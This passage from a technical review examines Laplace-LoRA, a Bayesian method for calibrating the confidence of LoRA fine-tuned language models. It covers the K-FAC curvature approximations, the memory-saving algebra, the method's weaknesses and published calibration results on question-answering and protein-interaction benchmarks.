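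These computations show that computing the factors is feasible, but they give less evidence about whether the resulting variances are accurate. Heo and colleagues judged influence estimates largely by how well they ranked training examples. On GPT-2, where they could check the estimates by retraining the model, EK-FAC did best among the methods that scale to billions of parameters. Retraining the OLMo models would have taken too much compute, so they used EK-FAC itself as the reference. Multiplying the GGN and λ by the same number also leaves a ranking unchanged but changes every posterior variance. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the average EK-FAC eigenvalue. This is a sensible way to stabilise an inverse, but it makes λ depend on the training data through the curvature, and a prior has to be independent of those data.

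## Laplace-LoRA: the computation on a seven-billion-parameter model

Yang and colleagues presented Laplace-LoRA at ICLR 2024 as the first Bayesian method designed for LoRA weights. It starts from an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint, computes K-FAC factors for the adapters, adds the prior and predicts with the linearised model. The main difficulty was memory, because applying K-FAC directly would have needed about as much memory for the curvature as the whole fine-tuning run.

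### Fine-tuning and the two adapter layers

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in the standard way, for 10,000 steps on batches of four questions, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 attention layers and on the output layer. For multiple-choice questions they kept only the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D, which made the model a four-way classifier. The 64 attention adapters have 65,536 weights each, or 4.2 million together, and the output adapter adds about 0.3 million. The total is about 4.5 million, fewer than the six million that Yang and colleagues give.

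K-FAC needs linear layers, each with an input and an output. Yang and colleagues treat the adapter BAa as two such layers in a row. The first, A, turns 4,096 activations into eight numbers, and the second, B, turns those eight back into 4,096. If g is the gradient at the output of B, backpropagation gives Bᵀg at the output of A. Each layer then has one small factor and one large one:

| Layer | Input factor U | Output-gradient factor V |
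|---|---|---|
| A (8 by 4,096) | E[aaᵀ], 4,096 by 4,096 | E[BᵀggᵀB], 8 by 8 |
| B (4,096 by 8) | E[AaaᵀAᵀ], 8 by 8 | E[ggᵀ], 4,096 by 4,096 |

To estimate the factors, one runs the training questions through the finished checkpoint and backpropagates from sampled labels. Yang and colleagues' Fisher formula uses gradients of the probability instead of the log probability, which is an error. Taken literally, it would multiply each term by the squared probability of the sampled label. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies Laplace-LoRA to language models that generate text by diffusion, correctly includes the logarithm.

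### Keeping ten directions of the large factor

A 4,096 by 4,096 factor has as many entries as the corresponding frozen weight matrix and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Each adapter needs two such factors, which together have 512 times as many entries as the adapter. For the 64 attention adapters, these factors would take up 8.6 gigabytes, more than the 8.3 gigabytes used by the entire fine-tuning run on one of the data sets.

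Yang and colleagues therefore store only a low-rank version of the large factor, CCᵀ, where C has 4,096 rows and ten columns. C takes up 164 kilobytes. Computing the full factor first and compressing it afterwards would defeat the purpose, so they build C as the data come in:

1. Start with C equal to zero.
2. Append the next vector (an activation vector for A, a gradient for B) to C as an eleventh column.
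3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of this matrix, which expresses it through perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures its size.
4. Keep the ten largest directions, scaled by their singular values, as the new C, and repeat.

The SVD also produces a rotation of the columns, which the algorithm can discard because it cancels in CCᵀ.

The result can differ from the best rank-10 approximation of the full factor. Suppose we keep one direction instead of ten, and the vectors are (3, 0) followed by a hundred copies of (0, 2). Each new vector is shorter than the stored one, so the algorithm drops it. It ends with 9 in the first direction and 0 in the second, while the true totals are 9 and 400. The loss should be less extreme with ten directions and vectors that partly overlap. Adding several vectors at a time, which Yang and colleagues mention as an option,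 would also help.

Truncation can only remove curvature, so it never narrows the posterior. An adapter matrix has 32,768 weights, but a rank-10 factor combined with an 8 by 8 factor can have curvature in at most 80 directions. In the other 32,688, the posterior has the same variance as the prior, 1/λ. The exact GGN is also low-rank, though less so. Winogrande-small, the smallest data set, has 640 two-way questions, each of which can constrain one direction, so the exact block for an adapter matrix could have curvature in up to 640 directions.

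### Adding the prior without building the matrix

Let D be an 8 by 8 matrix such that DDᵀ equals the small factor multiplied by N, the number of training examples. With K = D ⊗ C, the posterior precision for B is

P = KKᵀ + λI

For A the order of the Kronecker product is reversed but the algebra is the same. P is 32,768 by 32,768, and Laplace-LoRA needs two things from it: the log determinant, for fitting λ with the marginal likelihood, and the inverse, for prediction. Since K has only 80 columns, both come from the 80 by 80 matrix

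M = I + KᵀK/λ = I + (DᵀD ⊗ CᵀC)/λ

(Yang and colleagues describe a 40 by 40 matrix in their appendix because they assume adapters of rank 4 there. Their experiments used rank 8.)

The matrix determinant lemma gives the log determinant:

log det P = 32,768 log λ + log det M

The Woodbury identity gives the inverse, which is the posterior covariance:

P⁻¹ = I/λ − K M⁻¹ Kᵀ/λ²

Both are easy to check on a model with two weights. Let K be the single column (3, 4) and λ = 1. Then P has rows (10, 12) and (12, 17), and its determinant is 170 − 144 = 26. M is the single number 1 + 3² + 4² = 26, so the determinants agree. The covariance is I − KKᵀ/26.

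Prediction never requires the full covariance either. If gᵢ is the gradient of logit i with respect to the weights of one adapter matrix, that matrix contributes

gᵢᵀgⱼ/λ − (Kᵀgᵢ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (Kᵀgⱼ)/λ²

to the covariance of logits i and j. One adds up the contributions of all the adapter matrices. The first term is the covariance under the prior alone, and the second is the part that the training data have removed. Because of the Kronecker structure, Kᵀgᵢ reduces to the product CᵀGᵢD, where Gᵢ is the gradient arranged as a 4,096 by 8 matrix, and the result has just 80 entries.

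In the two-weight model, a logit with gradient (3, 4) has a prior variance of 25. The training data constrain exactly this direction, so the variance falls to 25 − 625/26 = 0.96. A logit with gradient (4, −3) also has a prior variance of 25, but its gradient is perpendicular to K, so its variance stays at 25.

Two of the paper's algorithms mislabel the precision, F + λI, as the covariance. The covariance is the inverse of this matrix, as in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). Code that followed the algorithms as printed would give the logits the most variance in the directions that the data constrain best. The software documentation, *Bayesian Lora*, uses the prior variance s2, which is 1/λ, so readers comparing it with the formulas also have to invert that number.

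### Sampling against the shortcuts

The last step is to sample logit vectors and average their probabilities. For a question with four answers, Yang and colleagues draw each vector by multiplying a random normal vector by the Cholesky factor of the 4 by 4 covariance and adding the checkpoint's logits. The Cholesky factor is a triangular matrix whose product with its own transpose equals the covariance.

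Yang and colleagues compared sampling with the full covariance to three alternatives on Llama 2 7B: sampling each logit independently, the probit approximation with a separate factor for each logit, and the Laplace bridge. Full-covariance sampling consistently gave the highest accuracy and was among the best methods on NLL. The Laplace bridge was often the worst, and the other two alternatives sometimes did worse than full-covariance sampling. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the covariances between logits, which all three alternatives ignore.

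Covariances matter because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose two answers have logits of 2 and 0, each with a variance of 4. If the logits always rise and fall together, their difference stays at 2 and the first answer's probability stays at 0.88. If they always move in opposite directions, the difference has a variance of 16 and the probability drops to about 0.68. The probit approximation divides both logits by 1.60 and gives 0.78 in either case. It can also change which answer is most probable. For example, logits of 2 and 1.8 with variances of 4 and 0 become 1.25 and 1.8.

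The Laplace bridge replaces the Gaussian over logits with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors whose average is easy to compute. In Yang and colleagues' formula, each Dirichlet parameter is inversely proportional to the variance of its logit. If all the logits have the same variance, the variance cancels in the average, so the predicted probabilities are the same for a variance of 1 as for a variance of 100. An overconfident model with similar variances across its answers would then stay overconfident, which may partly explain the bridge's poor results.

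### The cost of computing the factors

Yang and colleagues measured the time and memory of fine-tuning with and without the Laplace step on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions:

| Data set | Training questions | Seconds, LoRA | Seconds, with Laplace | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 8,287 | 8,442 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,560 | 8,684 | 8,839 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
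| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 10,500 | 11,141 | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 10,301 | 10,942 | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 9,268 | 10,526 | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 16,964 | 17,636 | 4.0% | 4.3% |

These timings include computing the factors ten times, once every 1,000 steps. A practitioner needs to compute them only once, for the final checkpoint, and Yang and colleagues estimate that the extra time would then be around 1%.

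The timings don't reliably show how the extra time Laplace-LoRA takes grows with the amount of data. It is exactly 155 seconds for both Winogrande sets, although one has four times as many questions as the other, and exactly 641 seconds for both ARC sets, although one has twice as many. But the extra time is small compared with the time for fine-tuning, and much smaller than the time for an ensemble, which repeats the fine-tuning for every member.

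### One backward pass per logit

Prediction takes more computation than these figures suggest. An ordinary fine-tuned model answers a question with one forward pass. Laplace-LoRA also needs the gradient of every answer's logit with respect to all the adapter weights, which adds four backward passes for a question with four options. Methods that sample weights typically run ten forward passes instead. Samplawski and colleagues' 2026 benchmark timed Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA was slower than a plain fine-tuned model, and its peak memory grew much faster with model size than that of any other method in the benchmark.

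Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They could not run Laplace-LoRA on it with an 80-gigabyte GPU, even after compressing the weights to eight bits and processing one test question at a time. The cause is more likely to be the backward pass, which has to keep intermediate activations from the whole network, or the way the software carries it out, than the gradients themselves. The adapters had 9.6 million weights, so the gradients of four logits would fill only about 150 megabytes.

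The number of logits is the obstacle for free-form text. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, computing the full logit covariances for a 200-token answer would take 6.4 million backward passes. The Jacobian for a single token would take up about 570 gigabytes. Many models have larger vocabularies, up to about 256,000 tokens according to *CSV-Decode* (2025).

One way to avoid the full covariance is to compute it for only the few most probable tokens, which ignores uncertainty about the rest. Another is to draw a set of weights from the posterior and put it through the linearised model. Forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives along with the forward pass, gives the resulting change in every logit at once, so the amount of computation depends on the number of draws instead of the vocabulary size. For an answer that is already written, a single backward pass gives the gradient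 of its total log probability, which can be used to compute a variance.

Yang and colleagues' experiments all used classification, so they provide no evidence for any of these options. Samplawski and colleagues (2025) name the restriction to multiple-choice data as a limitation of both their own work and that of Yang and colleagues. A small variance on an answer letter such as B also means something different from a small variance on each word of a paragraph, because a model's uncertainty can be about the wording rather than the facts.

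### A checkpoint trained without the prior

Because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay, their checkpoint is at best a maximum-likelihood estimate and not the MAP estimate.

The consequences depend on the curvature. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the NLL, where a weight has the value w and the loss has curvature h. Adding the prior moves the minimum of the quadratic to

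w × h/(h + λ)

With w = 0.5 and λ = 1, the weight should move to 0.495 if h = 99, to 0.25 if h = 1, and to zero if h = 0. Laplace-LoRA gets the posterior's width right in all three cases but leaves its centre at 0.5. An overconfident checkpoint has little curvature, so many of its weights may be closer to the cases with h = 1 and h = 0 than to the one with h = 99. For the same λ, the true MAP estimate would then have smaller weights and probably less confidence, even before the posterior is taken into account. Laplace-LoRA has to correct all of the overconfidence by widening the posterior.

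Turning on weight decay does not by itself solve the problem, because Laplace-LoRA fits λ only after training. The usual setting also has little effect. Samplawski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Winogrande-small with a weight decay of 0.01 and with none, and the two ECEs were 20.0 and 20.1 points. Antorán and colleagues, in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), describe other reasons why modern networks miss the minimum that the theory assumes. For example, training uses noisy gradients from small batches and often stops when a validation score peaks, whatever the loss.

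### Redundant directions in A and B

The adapter affects the model only through the product BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible 8 by 8 matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) calls this a gauge freedom and notes that a Gaussian with a separate variance for each rank direction cannot preserve it. Separate K-FAC blocks for A and B cannot preserve it either.

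Take R close to the identity, R = I + εX, with ε small and X any 8 by 8 matrix. To first order, A changes by −εXA and B by εBX. The change in the product is

εBXA − εBXA = 0

Moving the weights in this direction, d, does not change any logit to first order, whatever the input. Jd is therefore 0 for every example, and the exact GGN gives d a curvature of (Jd)ᵀS(Jd) = 0. X has 64 free entries, so each adapter has 64 such directions as long as A and B have full rank. The training data cannot constrain them, so their posterior variance should be 1/λ.

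The K-FAC blocks treat the two changes as if they were independent. Changing A alone does alter the logits, and changing B alone alters them by the same amount in the opposite direction. If each change has curvature q, the exact GGN gives

q + q − 2q = 0

where the −2q comes from the entries that link A to B. Separate blocks leave those entries out, which gives 2q. One can work out q from the factors in the table above. For both A and B it comes to

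q = N · trace(V_A X U_B Xᵀ)

where V_A and U_B are the two 8 by 8 factors. If both are invertible, q is positive for every X other than zero, so K-FAC reports curvature in all 64 directions where there is none. (Truncating the large factors changes the numbers but does not restore the missing entries.)

This result is derived, not measured experimentally, but it is a special case of a published result. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that the exact GGN is zero along directions in which the weights change but the network's outputs on the training data do not. They also note that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break this property.

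The linearised predictive offers some protection because, with the exact GGN, variance along a redundant direction d has no effect on the logits (Jd = 0). Sampling weights and running the original network is riskier. The terms in ε cancel, but −ε²BX²A remains, so a large step along d changes the product. Roy and colleagues trace the poor predictions from sampled weights to directions of this kind. In their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the linearised predictive gave 92.6% accuracy and sampling weights gave 14.6%, with the same prior precision.

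Using separate blocks for A and B still has some effect on the uncertainty in the logits. Deleting the entries that link A to B leaves the total curvature unchanged, so any curvature added to the redundant directions is taken from directions that change the logits. In the network with logit w₂w₁x from the previous section, the exact GGN puts all of its curvature of 198 into the direction that changes the product w₂w₁. Separate blocks put 99 there and 99 into the redundant direction, which is why the variance of the logit doubled.

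Even with the exact GGN, the prior makes the model's uncertainty depend on how the adapter's weights are scaled. An adapter with one weight in each matrix makes the same predictions with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, because the product ab is the same. But the logit's derivatives with respect to a and b are b and a, so with λ = 1 and an input of 1 its prior variance is a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The posterior variances are nearly equal if the training data constrain the product tightly. If the data barely constrain it, the second model would be far less confident than the first on inputs that depend on that adapter.

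A true MAP estimate would largely avoid this. *Efficient MCMC Sampling for Bayesian Matrix Factorization by Breaking Posterior Symmetries* (2020) proves, for a related model with two matrix factors, that zero-mean Gaussian priors reduce the transformations that produce interchangeable pairs from all invertible ones to a restricted class, such as rotations. In the one-weight example, the penalty on a² + b² is smaller for a = b = 1 than for the lopsided pair. Rotations still produce interchangeable pairs, but they do not affect the logit variance under a prior that treats all weights alike. Yang and colleagues use no weight decay, so nothing in their loss favours the balanced pair. LoRA starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the balance between them depends on the initial scale and the course of training. A fitted λ can compensate for an error in width that all the adapters share,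 but a single λ cannot correct both an adapter that is too wide and another that is too narrow.

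## Calibration of fine-tuned question-answering models

Laplace-LoRA relies on so many approximations that only experiments can show whether its variances are useful. Yang and colleagues ran the first experiments on their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models. The models were far less overconfident with Laplace-LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning alone, but Laplace-LoRA did only slightly better than temperature scaling. Most later work uses the same tests, although Samplawski and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning can improve a newer model only a little on most of these tasks.

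### The tasks and the competing methods

Each question in the two Winogrande data sets is a sentence to be completed with one of two options. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions with four options, and BoolQ contains true/false questions about a short passage. Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints from their 10,000-step runs on the benchmarks' public validation questions.

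They compared Laplace-LoRA with the plain checkpoint and four other methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout randomly zeroes some of the values entering the adapters, during testing as well as training, and averages ten forward passes.
- A checkpoint ensemble averages the predictions of the three most recent checkpoints from a single run.
- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of three adapters, each from its own fine-tuning run.
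- Last-layer Laplace does the same computation as Laplace-LoRA, but only for the adapter on the output layer.

### Results without a validation set

In the first experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on all the available questions. They chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which needs only the training data. The table gives the results after 5,000 steps, which they used as a rough substitute for early stopping. Each cell shows the ECE in percentage points followed by the NLL.

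| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkpoint | 31.2 / 3.15 | 31.0 / 3.28 | 13.4 / 1.26 | 23.0 / 1.51 | 16.1 / 0.99 | 4.0 / 0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4 / 2.81 | 29.6 / 2.82 | 12.4 / 1.11 | 22.2 / 1.41 | 15.0 / 0.95 | 4.1 / 0.35 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 29.7 / 2.58 | 27.0 / 2.36 | 9.8 / 0.80 | 17.4 / 0.87 | 12.4 / 0.76 | 1.2 / 0.33 |
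| Deep ensemble | 24.7 / 2.46 | 21.9 / 2.32 | 9.9 / 0.83 | 17.9 / 1.18 | 13.3 / 0.87 | 3.5 / 0.34 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 22.8 / 0.98 | 18.2 / 1.21 | 11.6 / 0.87 | 22.6 / 1.45 | 15.8 / 0.97 | 4.0 / 0.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 2.1 / 0.60 | 7.4 / 0.88 | 5.4 / 0.49 | 7.4 / 0.63 | 6.4 / 0.65 | 2.1 / 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA has the lowest ECE and NLL on every task except BoolQ. The largest change is on Winogrande-small, where the ECE falls from 31.2 points to 2.1 and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60. Accuracy hardly changes, from 67.4% to 67.3%.

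Winogrande questions have two options, so giving each a probability of 0.5 yields an NLL of 0.69. The plain checkpoint's NLL is 3.15, more than four times as high, even though it answered two thirds of the questions correctly. Nearly all of this loss comes from the questions it got wrong, where the average NLL is about 9.7, which corresponds to giving the correct option a probability of 1 in 16,000.

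Laplace-LoRA removes these large penalties, but its NLL of 0.60 is still only a little better than the coin toss. Much of the remaining loss is due to the model's limited accuracy. If we kept the model's answers but replaced its confidence on every question with 0.673, its overall accuracy, the NLL would be 0.63. Laplace-LoRA's 0.60 is slightly lower, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are more likely to be right. On Winogrande-medium, where the accuracy is 73.4%, the same rule would give an NLL of 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63.

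The size of the problem varies a lot between tasks, and the number of passes through the training data explains much of the variation. A model that is always 100% certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so this is the highest ECE that overconfidence alone can produce. At 5,000 steps of four questions each, the model has processed 20,000 questions, which means 31 passes through Winogrande-small but only two through BoolQ:

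| Data set | Passes by step 5,000 | Error rate | ECE of the plain checkpoint | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 31 | 32.6% | 31.2 | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18 | 33.7% | 31.0 | 92% |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 15.3% | 13.4 | 88% |
| Winogrande-medium | 7.8 | 26.6% | 23.0 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 4.0 | 21.3% | 16.1 | 76% |
| BoolQ | 2.1 | 13.9% | 4.0 | 29% |

After 31 passes the model was almost as overconfident as it could be. The number of steps was the same for every task, so these figures can't separate the effect of repeating the questions from that of having fewer of them. Either way, the plain BoolQ checkpoint was already fairly well calibrated. There the checkpoint ensemble, which needs no extra training, had an ECE of 1.2 points against 2.1 for Laplace-LoRA, and an NLL of 0.33 against 0.34. (Yang and colleagues write that Laplace-LoRA had the best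 NLL on every data set, which their BoolQ figures contradict.)

Yang and colleagues also tested Laplace-LoRA on the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in each run, which nobody could identify without the test answers. It still improved calibration considerably there, so stopping training earlier would not have made the correction unnecessary.

The deep ensemble was more accurate than Laplace-LoRA on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Averaging the predictions of adapters from separate runs can correct mistakes, while Laplace-LoRA keeps the mean logits of a single checkpoint and mostly changes the model's confidence.

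### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs held-out data, so for the second experiment Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of the questions and kept 20% for validation. They used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and fitted both the temperature and the Laplace prior by minimising the NLL on the validation questions. The cells again show ECE and NLL:

| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
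|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkpoint | 30.8 / 2.75 | 26.1 / 1.64 | 8.9 / 0.54 | 24.9 / 2.43 | 9.8 / 0.71 | 7.4 / 0.43 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 / 0.68 | 4.6 / 0.90 | 4.7 / 0.43 | 6.3 / 0.58 | 7.2 / 0.67 | 2.5 / 0.35 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 11.6 / 0.68 | 5.6 / 0.94 | 4.2 / 0.44 | 3.8 / 0.56 | 5.4 / 0.66 | 1.7 / 0.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 / 0.66 | 7.5 / 0.86 | 3.4 / 0.41 | 4.8 / 0.55 | 3.5 / 0.62 | 1.9 / 0.34 |

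Laplace-LoRA has a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six tasks, but by at most 0.05. On Winogrande-small, temperature scaling lowers the NLL by 2.07 and Laplace-LoRA by 2.09, so a single fitted temperature achieves 99% of the improvement. The exception is OpenBookQA, where the plain checkpoint needs less correction and temperature scaling lowers the NLL by 0.04, compared with 0.09 for Laplace-LoRA.

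Laplace-LoRA has a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five tasks, but temperature scaling has the lower ECE on ARC-Challenge, with 4.6 points against 7.5. This gap is hard to interpret because the ARC-Challenge test set has only 295 questions after Yang and colleagues removed the few without exactly four options. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions fell evenly into ten bins, with confidences from 0.3 to 1, each bin would have about 30 questions, and chance alone would make the observed accuracy in a bin differ from the confidence by about 6 points on average. The model's expected ECE would therefore be about 6 points, which is between the scores of the two methods.

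The NLL does not have this upward bias, so it is better for close comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL, at 0.86 against 0.90, and higher accuracy, at 66.9% against 64.9%. Averaging over the uncertainty in the logits can change the top-ranked answer when there are four options, though not when there are two. But the two-point difference in accuracy amounts to about six questions.

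On Winogrande-small, neither Laplace-LoRA nor temperature scaling produced informative confidence scores. Accuracy was 67%, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.67 would yield an NLL of about 0.63, lower than Laplace-LoRA's 0.66 and temperature scaling's 0.68. The validation set had only 128 questions, which may be too few to fit even one parameter well.

Working without a validation set should also help most when the data set is small. On Winogrande-small, Laplace-LoRA reached an NLL of 0.60 in the first experiment, where all 640 questions were available for training, while temperature scaling reached 0.68 in the second. Laplace-LoRA also did better on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, by 0.01 to 0.02, but temperature scaling did better on ARC-Easy (0.43 against 0.49) and Winogrande-medium (0.58 against 0.63). These differences also reflect the choice of checkpoint, which a validation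 set helps to make. On ARC-Easy, the plain checkpoint has an NLL of 0.54 in the second experiment and 1.26 in the first.

Last-layer Laplace improved most between the two experiments. With the marginal likelihood it had barely changed the predictions on Winogrande-medium, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. With a prior fitted on validation questions, it had a lower ECE than full Laplace-LoRA on three of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the variance of the logits. In the full method, almost all of that variance came from adapters below the output layer. A last-layer posterior leaves those adapters out, and the marginal likelihood gave it too little variance to correct the overconfidence. Fitting the prior to the validation NLL simply widens the last-layer posterior until the predictions are cautious enough. (Yang and colleagues describe this as increasing the prior precision,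 but a higher precision would narrow the posterior.)

They point out that the resulting last-layer posterior is very different from what Bayesian inference over all the adapters would give. It works more like temperature scaling, a recalibration method with one adjustable number, except that the amount of correction can vary between questions.

### Questions from other subjects

In theory, Laplace-LoRA should have a clearer advantage over temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions, because it can correct them more strongly than familiar ones.

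Yang and colleagues tested this with models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The two ARC data sets, which also contain science questions, served as a small change of subject. For a larger one they took computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They used both of the OpenBookQA checkpoints described above, the one from step 5,000 and the one chosen on validation accuracy. The table shows the ECE:

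| Test questions | Step 5,000: plain | Step 5,000: Laplace-LoRA | Validation choice: plain | Validation choice: temperature scaling | Validation choice: last-layer Laplace | Validation choice: Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
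| Engineering | 38.4 | 25.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 35.2 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |

Starting from step 5,000, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE and NLL on all six sets of questions. But the model was still badly overconfident in the four MMLU subjects. Giving all four options equal probability scores an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA did worse than that on health (1.50), engineering (1.58) and law (1.74), and slightly better on computer science (1.35).

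Choosing a better checkpoint helped about as much as the Laplace approximation in these subjects. On engineering, the checkpoint chosen on validation accuracy had an ECE of 20.7 points and an NLL of 1.42 without the Laplace approximation, compared with 25.5 points and 1.58 for Laplace-LoRA applied to the step-5,000 checkpoint.

At the validation-chosen checkpoint, Laplace-LoRA's NLL on OpenBookQA itself was 0.05 lower than that of temperature scaling. It was lower by 0.04 to 0.05 on the ARC data sets, computer science and engineering, lower by 0.01 on health, and higher by 0.03 on law. The advantage did not grow as the questions became less familiar, though it should have if the variances had responded well to unfamiliar material.

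Last-layer Laplace had the lowest ECE in all four of these subjects. On law, its ECE was 15.7 points against 23.9 for the full method, and its NLL was 1.49 against 1.68. All the methods answered about 37% of the law questions correctly, so the difference lies in their confidence. This difference may not be reliable, because Yang and colleagues seem to have run the Laplace methods only once on these questions. The standard deviations for both Laplace methods are zero on every shifted test set, while those of the other methods are not.

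### Changing the curvature, the layers and the model

Yang and colleagues also replaced K-FAC with a diagonal approximation. When they chose λ using the marginal likelihood, the results were inconsistent. On Winogrande-medium, the diagonal version had a lower NLL than K-FAC (0.55 against 0.63). On BoolQ, it had an ECE of 17.0 points, up from 4.0 for the plain checkpoint. The error rate on BoolQ was 13.9%, so overconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE that high. The diagonal posterior must have been so wide that the model became underconfident on at least some of the questions.

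They take these results as evidence that the correlations in K-FAC are important, but their validation-set experiment complicates this conclusion. When they fitted λ on validation questions, the diagonal version's NLL was within 0.01 of the K-FAC version's on all six tasks. K-FAC may therefore matter mainly because it improves the choice of λ by marginal likelihood, and less because it gives more accurate variances for individual questions. This would make sense at an overconfident checkpoint, where the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

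Restricting the posterior to 8, 16 or 24 of the model's 32 layers made less difference. Yang and colleagues found no conclusive trend, except that using more than eight layers usually improved the NLL. The 24-layer version matched or slightly beat the full 32-layer version on every task, with an NLL of 0.58 compared with 0.63 on Winogrande-medium and 0.62 compared with 0.65 on OpenBookQA. The variance added by including more layers therefore does not always improve results, even when λ can be adjusted for it.

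The method also worked less reliably on Mistral-7B, another open model of similar size. These runs used no validation set:

| Data set | ECE, plain | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, plain | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 22.0 | 8.2 | 2.38 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.1 | 21.8 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.5 | 21.6 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Winogrande-medium | 13.5 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
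| OpenBookQA | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BoolQ | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The NLL improved on every task, but the ECE rose on both ARC data sets. On ARC-Easy the ECE reached 21.6 points with an accuracy of 89.4%, so the correction again went too far. If the model was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was only 68%. The NLL could still fall because it penalises a few confident mistakes more heavily than general caution. On ARC-Easy, a user who needed accurate probabilities would have done better with the plain checkpoint or with the checkpoint ensemble, which had an ECE of 7.1 points and the same NLL as Laplace-LoRA.

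Simpler methods were often better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA on RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on six text-classification tasks. Without a validation set, either dropout or a checkpoint ensemble had the lowest ECE on five of the six. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, dropout had an ECE of 1.2 points and Laplace-LoRA 5.0. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint ensemble had an ECE of 8.5 points and Laplace-LoRA 12.4. But neither simpler method was dependable. The checkpoint ensemble, for example, was worse calibrated than the plain checkpoint on three tasks, including CoLA, where its ECE was 13.6 points.

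Yang and colleagues suspect that dropout did better here than on Llama 2 because the standard RoBERTa classifier has an extra hidden layer with its own dropout. Dropout's advantage shrank on the larger RoBERTa-large model, where Laplace-LoRA had the lowest or tied-lowest NLL on five of the six tasks.

### Predicting protein interactions

Another group has since applied the method to biology. In *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis*, Jantre, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the general-purpose Llama-3-8B and the biomedical BioMedGPT-LM-7B to predict whether two proteins interact in a given disease.

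Engel and Park (2024) created the task in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Predicting Protein Behavior under Radiation Exposure* by turning existing interaction data into yes/no questions that each name two proteins. Their fine-tuned Llama 3 models answered between 88% and 94% of the questions correctly, depending on the disease. Across their protein tasks, the correct predictions tended to involve well-studied proteins with standard names. A Bayesian model might reasonably report more uncertainty about less familiar proteins, but Jantre and colleagues give only averages over all the test questions.

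Their three data sets contain 11,762 protein pairs for neurodegenerative diseases, 10,262 for metabolic disorders and 1,866 for cancer, with 20% of each for testing. They compared a single rank-16 adapter, an ensemble of three such adapters, and Laplace-LoRA with λ fixed at 0.1. The cells show ECE and NLL:

| Disease and base model | Single adapter | Ensemble of three | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
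| Neurodegenerative, Llama-3 | 9.5 / 0.362 | 8.8 / 0.302 | 5.2 / 0.317 |
| Neurodegenerative, BioMedGPT | 11.9 / 0.539 | 8.7 / 0.363 | 3.3 / 0.320 |
| Metabolic, Llama-3 | 8.4 / 0.398 | 5.1 / 0.308 | 7.1 / 0.374 |
| Metabolic, BioMedGPT | 11.3 / 0.542 | 6.2 / 0.354 | 3.7 / 0.385 |
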